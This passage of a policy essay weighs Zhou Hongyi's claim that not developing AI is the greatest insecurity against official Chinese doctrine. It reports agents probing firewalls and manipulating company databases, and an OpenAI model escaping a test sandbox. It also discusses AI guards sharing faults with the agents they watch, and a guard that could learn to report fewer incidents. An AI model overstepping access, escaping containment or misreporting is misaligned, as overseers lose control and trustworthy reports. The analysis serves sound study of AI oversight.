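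360 also tried and failed to make the most capable kind of agent safe. OpenClaw, nicknamed "the lobster" in China, is an open-ended agent that pursues a user's goal by downloading software and writing new tools. Zhou said such agents have probed firewalls and tried to manipulate databases inside a company network. 360 spent half a year on a "safe lobster" before concluding that nobody can predict what an open-ended agent will do. It then switched to a more manageable design, modelled on Anthropic's Claude Code, that isolates the agent and strictly limits its tools.

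This is probably the best evidence on the fourth premise, and it supports both sides. 360 kept developing agents and made them safer. But it managed the risk by giving up a more powerful design that it could not control, and the pause letter called for similar restraint from the leading laboratories for at least six months.

### Can one AI guard another?

The main objection to the scheme is that the guard may have the same faults as the agent it guards. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, and its guard misses one attempt in 100. If their errors are independent, one task in 100,000 goes wrong. Now suppose that half of the dangerous attempts come from a mistake that the guard shares, such as a false belief about which files are safe to delete, so that it misses all of these. About one task in 2,000 then goes wrong, fifty times as many, and making the guard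 better at catching the other half hardly helps. (The numbers are invented.)

古 reported that 360 trains its security model on twenty years of security data and the experience of its specialists. This different training should reduce the number of mistakes the model shares with the models it monitors, but it may not remove the fault Zhou worries about most, the tendency to reach goals by any means. He attributes that tendency to all of today's large models, and a security model also has a goal. If it were rewarded for a low number of incidents, for instance, it could learn to report fewer of them.

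Zhou does not seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest he comes is his claim in the October interview that traditional security no longer works, that no shield is unbreakable, and that only another group of AIs can fight an AI that is out of control. If he is right, AI guards are the only option, but they could still be unreliable.

Zhou's sandbox is a better answer because it does not depend on the guard's judgement. But OpenAI's model escaped from a sandbox by exploiting the kind of flaw that AI is now good at finding. 360 says that 图龙锋 has found flaws in OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the platforms that agents run on are not fully secure either. Defenders can use such a tool to repair a sandbox, but an agent with the same skill can find flaws that let it escape. It is not known whether people could then shut the agent down. Axios' *The scramble to build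 AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

### Is certain loss of control manageable?

Zhou argues that even if loss of control is certain, the risk can be managed, because what matters is how much harm results. If a pet mouse gets loose, he said, the worst that happens is that its owner loses it, whereas a loose tiger or mastiff is dangerous to its owner. He doubted that today's agents would cause a severe disaster. On this view, managing the risk means limiting the damage, as a fire brigade does in a city where some fires are certain.

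The two claims are therefore compatible, provided that people notice each failure, contain it and recover from it. If the guards let through one failure a year for every million of Zhou's ten billion agents, there would be 10,000 failures a year. A country can tolerate that if somebody loses a day's work each time. But if one failure in 10,000 brings down a power grid, the country should expect to lose a grid about once a year.

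But development turns mice into tigers, and most of Zhou's evidence for loss of control describes this happening. Agents can now operate production lines. They can find software flaws cheaply, and anyone with the computing power can copy a fairly good AI hacker a thousand times. He added that self-improvement could take AI beyond human understanding and control. So even if the fourth premise is true of the agents of 2026, it will be true of the ones he expects two or three years later only if containment improves as fast as the agents do. There is some hope of this because better models will make better guards, but 360's experience with the lobster suggests that containment can fall behind.

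In 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026), Zhou warned in July that escapes by AI agents will become more frequent if the industry keeps loosening its safety limits while it speeds up, and that little time remains to build defences. Slower development would give defenders more time, which was the reasoning behind the pause letter. Zhou does not conclude that development should slow, presumably because he believes that others will not stop.

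His views on access are also hard to reconcile. He wants only authorised business customers to use a Chinese Mythos, because open access would let ordinary people carry out cyberattacks. Yet he told 钛媒体 that open source, which lets anyone download a model, is certain to win, and treats it as China's best chance against the United States. If an openly released model can find flaws as well as Mythos, the authorisation scheme will no longer keep that ability from attackers.

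### 360's commercial interest

360 sells the defences that Zhou recommends. He said in October that the company will not compete on base models, the general-purpose models on which others build, and will concentrate on agent platforms and AI security. It therefore earns money when agents spread, and would lose future customers if development halted. It also earns money when people fear agents, so a belief that loss of control is certain should bring it customers. In 2025 and 2026 Zhou asked the state to support firms with both security and AI skills, a description that closely fits 360.

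The company's figures for 图龙锋 need checking for the same reason. According to 新浪网, 360 was claiming by late July to have found more than 6,000 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed nearly 200, or about 3%. A notice that 财经网 labels as company publicity put the total since the June launch at more than 10,000 by September, including flaws in Windows and Office that had gone unnoticed for years. The unconfirmed flaws may be waiting for review, or many may be trivial or false alarms. The totals are of little use without the number of serious flaws and the number repaired.

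Even if the total were fully confirmed, it would not show whether 360 can prevent loss of control. To show that, 360 would have to publish how many dangerous actions by agents its guards caught in trials and how many they missed. Zhou said in October that American companies now prove they have reached AGI by announcing that their models can find flaws, and 360 advertises its own "Chinese Mythos" in much the same way.

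Zhou's commercial interest in AI security doesn't refute his argument, but it does affect how far to take his word for it. He would probably say that AI needs AI guards whether or not it was true, so his saying it is weak evidence. The case has to rest on things that others can check, such as OpenAI's disclosure of the escape. His admission that 360 worked for half a year on a safe open-ended agent and gave up deserves more trust than the flaw counts, because it does nothing to help sell guards for such agents.

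## How the argument compares with official Chinese policy

Chinese officials use Zhou's sentence too, but they add a point that he leaves out. In May 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全*. It contains the words 不发展是最大的不安全 ("not developing is the greatest insecurity"), followed by the point that there can be no high-quality development without a high level of security.

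### Coordinating development and security

Official policy calls this pairing "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Xi (2016) gave a version of it for the internet in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, saying that security is the precondition of development, that development is the guarantee of security, and that the two "must progress in step".

Much of the speech is consistent with Zhou's argument. Xi said that those who move too slowly fall behind, that foreign control of core technology was China's "greatest hidden danger", and that it would be a mistake to pursue absolute security regardless of cost. He also wanted to "manage technology with technology", which seems to anticipate Zhou's idea of using models to govern models. But Xi added that "not being aware of risks is the biggest risk". Since he used both superlatives in the same speech,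 it is hard to read them as a ranking, and Zhou's "greatest insecurity" may not be one either.

The formula became prominent as a correction to an older policy. For decades the party judged local officials largely by economic growth, believing that growth would solve its other problems, according to the introduction to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*. Under Xi, party leaders decided that growth at all costs had also produced corruption, pollution and dependence on foreign suppliers. In a 2022 manual they told officials that development was still essential but "not everything", and that security now had to protect it. Jie Dalei (节大磊), a scholar of international relations at Peking University, considers October 2020 an important date because the party's Central Committee then made the formula part of the guiding thought for the economy,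 in its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan.

The party shifted some emphasis from development to security, while Zhou's sentence, on its own, keeps the older emphasis. In the white paper, the government tries to put both first, calling development the "first task" (第一要务) and national security the "top-priority matter" (头等大事). In the paragraph with the sentence about insecurity, it also commits China to matching the speed of development to what society can bear. Zhou's 2023 statement contains no similar commitment. Elsewhere in the white paper, the government concedes that a country has no fewer problems after it develops than before.

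Even the head of China's civilian intelligence service publicly repeats that development and security deserve equal emphasis. He does so in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), although he also describes the great powers' contest over technology as "close-quarters combat".

### Where the sentence came from

Zhou very probably borrowed the argument from official policy. The government's cybersecurity strategy of December 2016, available in English as DigiChina's *National Cyberspace Security Strategy* (2016), appears to use the same words in its passage on balancing cybersecurity with development. As the founder of a Chinese security company, Zhou would know that document well. If so, in March 2023 he used an official line about the internet to argue against a proposed pause in AI.

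The idea that security depends on development was in circulation in China. Xinhua's *Development holds key to unraveling global security crisis* reported that China's ambassador to the United Nations, probably in December 2022, described development as the key to resolving the global security crisis. Economists have used the idea since. According to *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*, Zhang told a conference in 2024 that for a large developing country "development is the greatest security". Zhang was worried that American pressure would lure China into putting security before growth, and was not talking about AI.

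These official and academic uses refer to the development of a whole country or of its internet. According to the white paper, security loses its foundation when development and reform stall. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that China must develop every technology at full speed, because a country can keep growing while it holds back one kind of AI model. Zhou's conclusion also depends on his premise that large models determine a country's strength.

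### When the two aims conflict

Jie explains that governments have to coordinate development and security because the two aims compete for limited resources, even though they often support each other. Wealth pays for defence, and an economy needs basic order. But a state has to divide its budget between weapons and civilian needs. It also has to choose between an efficient economy, which relies on specialisation and trade, and a resilient one with spare capacity and suppliers at home. Extra spending on either aim brings smaller gains as the state spends more on it.

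The relationship between development and security also changes as a country grows. Other states may feel threatened and try to contain it, so that its pursuit of security harms its development. Its idea of security also tends to expand from protecting its territory to shaping its surroundings, and it can feel less secure as it becomes stronger.

Zhou's sentence covers only the mutual support between development and security. In AI the two also compete for resources, since a company short of chips must choose between training a larger model and testing the one it has. 360 itself faces containment through US export controls. If Jie is right that ambitions grow with power, catching up with American AI may not make China feel safe.

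His point about diminishing returns also weakens his claim that not developing AI is the "greatest" insecurity. Having no AI at all might well be worse for China than any risk it takes by building AI, but regulators never face that choice. They have to decide whether slightly faster development is worth slightly more danger, and his claim doesn't help them decide that.

Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security firm RealAI, said in May 2023 that more capable models would stay as fragile as before unless developers gave them dedicated safety training or reinforcement. Economic Daily's *在发展中治理完善人工智能大模型* (佘, 2023) also quotes Yang Zhou, who manages AI risk at Ant Group. He was closer to Zhou Hongyi's view, saying that people can face and solve AI's problems only while developing it. Both can be right only if developers devote part of their effort to safety.

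### What the AI texts ask of developers

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Regulators based them on the principle of 发展和安全并重, "equal weight to development and security". Companies that offer generative AI to the public must train it on lawfully obtained data, label generated images and video, and remove and report illegal content. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

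Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which again gives equal weight to development and security. It calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control at all times. The initiative is a diplomatic proposal to other governments, so it imposes no legal duties on companies.

The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, kept the principle of equal weight but also called innovation in AI the "first task", which is close to Zhou's order of priorities. Version 2.0, issued in September 2025, added the principle 可信应用、防范失控 (trustworthy use and preventing loss of control). Here the committee is asking developers for more than Zhou now thinks they can deliver.

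At the World AI Conference in July 2026, the organisers again stressed equal weight for development and security, and AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Zhou attended, and afterwards told 封面新闻 (2026), in *周鸿祎亮相WAIC 2026*, that for the AI industry development always comes first (发展始终是第一位的). He repeated that not developing is the greatest insecurity, but also said that the industry must hold to a safety bottom line. 证券时报 covered him that day under a headline about promoting development and security equally, which suggests that his position differs little from the official one.

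Official Chinese policy treats development and security as separate aims that officials balance against each other, whereas Zhou treats development as part of security. In his view, slowing AI development is therefore itself a loss of security.

### A delayed release

Suppose regulators hold back a new model for three months to assess its security. With invented numbers, the assessment prevents 5 units of harm and the delay causes 3.

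Suppose a rule requiring assessments brings a security gain of 5 but delays development, a loss of 3. Under the official formula, regulators compare the two and approve the rule. Zhou would count the delay as a security loss, but security would still improve by 2, so he could approve the rule too. His claim that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity does not rule out assessments, and in 2024 he asked the state for some.

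Adding Zhou's claim to the official formula, as the government does in the white paper, changes the result. A delay may then count as both lost development and lost security, which makes the total 5 − 3 − 3 = −1. Counting it twice is fair only if it does two separate kinds of harm. Holding back a photo editor for three months costs its maker some sales and does almost nothing to national security. Holding back a Chinese counterpart of Mythos would cost sales and might also leave power stations open to attack. Zhou applies the argument that delay is dangerous to all AI, but it is therefore strongest for a few defensive systems.

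As part of the official formula, the government also promises in the white paper to mark out security boundaries and defend a bottom line, which means that some models should stay off the market however much money they would make.

Chinese regulators do delay releases. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after regulators had approved it. The delay was almost as long as the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter, although regulators were still writing the rules for much of that time. The letter's signatories wanted to stop training, whereas Baidu could keep training and improving its model while it waited, because the Interim Measures do not cover research and development that stays inside a company.

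The Chinese measures do not cover testing, so a release assessment offers little protection against an accident inside the laboratory. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox during a test.

The assessments also deal largely with a model's output. Providers must keep it in line with "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power. This fits the white paper, in which the government openly ranks political security, chiefly the party's rule, ahead of every other kind. China is thus willing to delay an AI product for the sake of *anquan*, but it has done so mainly to control speech, which is weak evidence of how long it would wait over a risk of losing control of AI.

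### Other views in the CPPCC

Qi Xiangdong is the best person to compare with Zhou because the two have much in common. China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025) credits him, too, with founding 360, where he became chief executive in 2005. He now chairs a rival security company, Qi-Anxin, and is also a CPPCC member. In March 2026 he told 中国电子报 (*为AI预设“安全护栏”非常有必要*, 2026) that innovation without security cannot go far or proceed steadily, and that AI needs guardrails set in advance.

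Qi wants developers to build security into an AI application throughout its life, and he wants clear red lines with firm responsibility for compliance. Like Zhou, he would use AI to defend against AI, but he wants defences always to stay ahead of the risk. Enforcing that aim would make developers wait whenever defences fell behind, whereas Zhou expects to solve problems as development goes on. Qi does not state this consequence, and he too rejects the idea that security and innovation are opposed. Both men sell AI safeguards, which gives them the same reason to talk up the danger, but they disagree about which aim to mention first, so commercial interest alone cannot explain Zhou's choice.

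Wang Jing, who heads the technology company Newland and has no security products to promote in this debate, goes further than Qi in one respect. She told 中国电子报 that ethical rules lag behind the technology and that some laboratories treat ethics as an afterthought. She wants the state to include ethics and risk control when it evaluates researchers and their institutions. She also said that unclear rules leave some companies afraid to use AI while others use it recklessly. If she is right, good rules could speed up adoption, a possibility Zhou's sentence excludes.

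A third member, He Han of the company 天娱数科, provides better support for Zhou. He warned that many Chinese applications are built on foreign open-source foundations and could collapse if foreign developers closed their models or barred China from using them. This would make a lack of development a security problem. But he recommends basic research, with patient investors and a high tolerance for failure, which is a different policy from hurrying to match the latest American model.

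Outside the CPPCC, Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter, told an industry meeting that work on the ethics and safety of superintelligence should begin at once. Hu Zhengkun of the AI company SenseTime was warier of open source than Zhou and urged caution while protections were incomplete, because opening up a model's abilities also exposes its weaknesses to criminals.

### Zhou's influence on policy

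Zhou and the government agree on much, but the dates suggest that he follows policy more than he shapes it. Xi had linked development with security in 2016, and the party had written that link into its economic planning by 2020. When the government published the sentence about insecurity in 2025, it could draw on its own earlier strategy and did not need to take the sentence from Zhou's Weibo post.

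Zhou called for AI security standards at the Two Sessions in March 2024, but the national standards committee had already issued security requirements for generative AI at the end of February. The agreement between his proposal and the requirements therefore does not show that the state was responding to him.

Regulators released a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, two weeks after Zhou's post. It would have required an assessment before any generative AI product reached the public. In the final text, they limited this requirement to services that can affect public opinion or mobilise people, and added the language about encouraging innovation. Nothing connects these changes to Zhou in particular. He would have welcomed them, but so would other Chinese companies with chatbots, and the regulators had invited public comments.

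Zhou has access to officials through the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, which he helps to chair. The committee works on standards, international governance and the growth of the industry, according to 任 and 杨. He can use his seat to persuade officials, who can also use a well-known entrepreneur to carry their message. Coverage of his CPPCC proposals describes what he asked for each year but does not report that any ministry adopted one. China Daily does quote Qi as saying that government departments responded well to some of his suggestions, though he does not name them.
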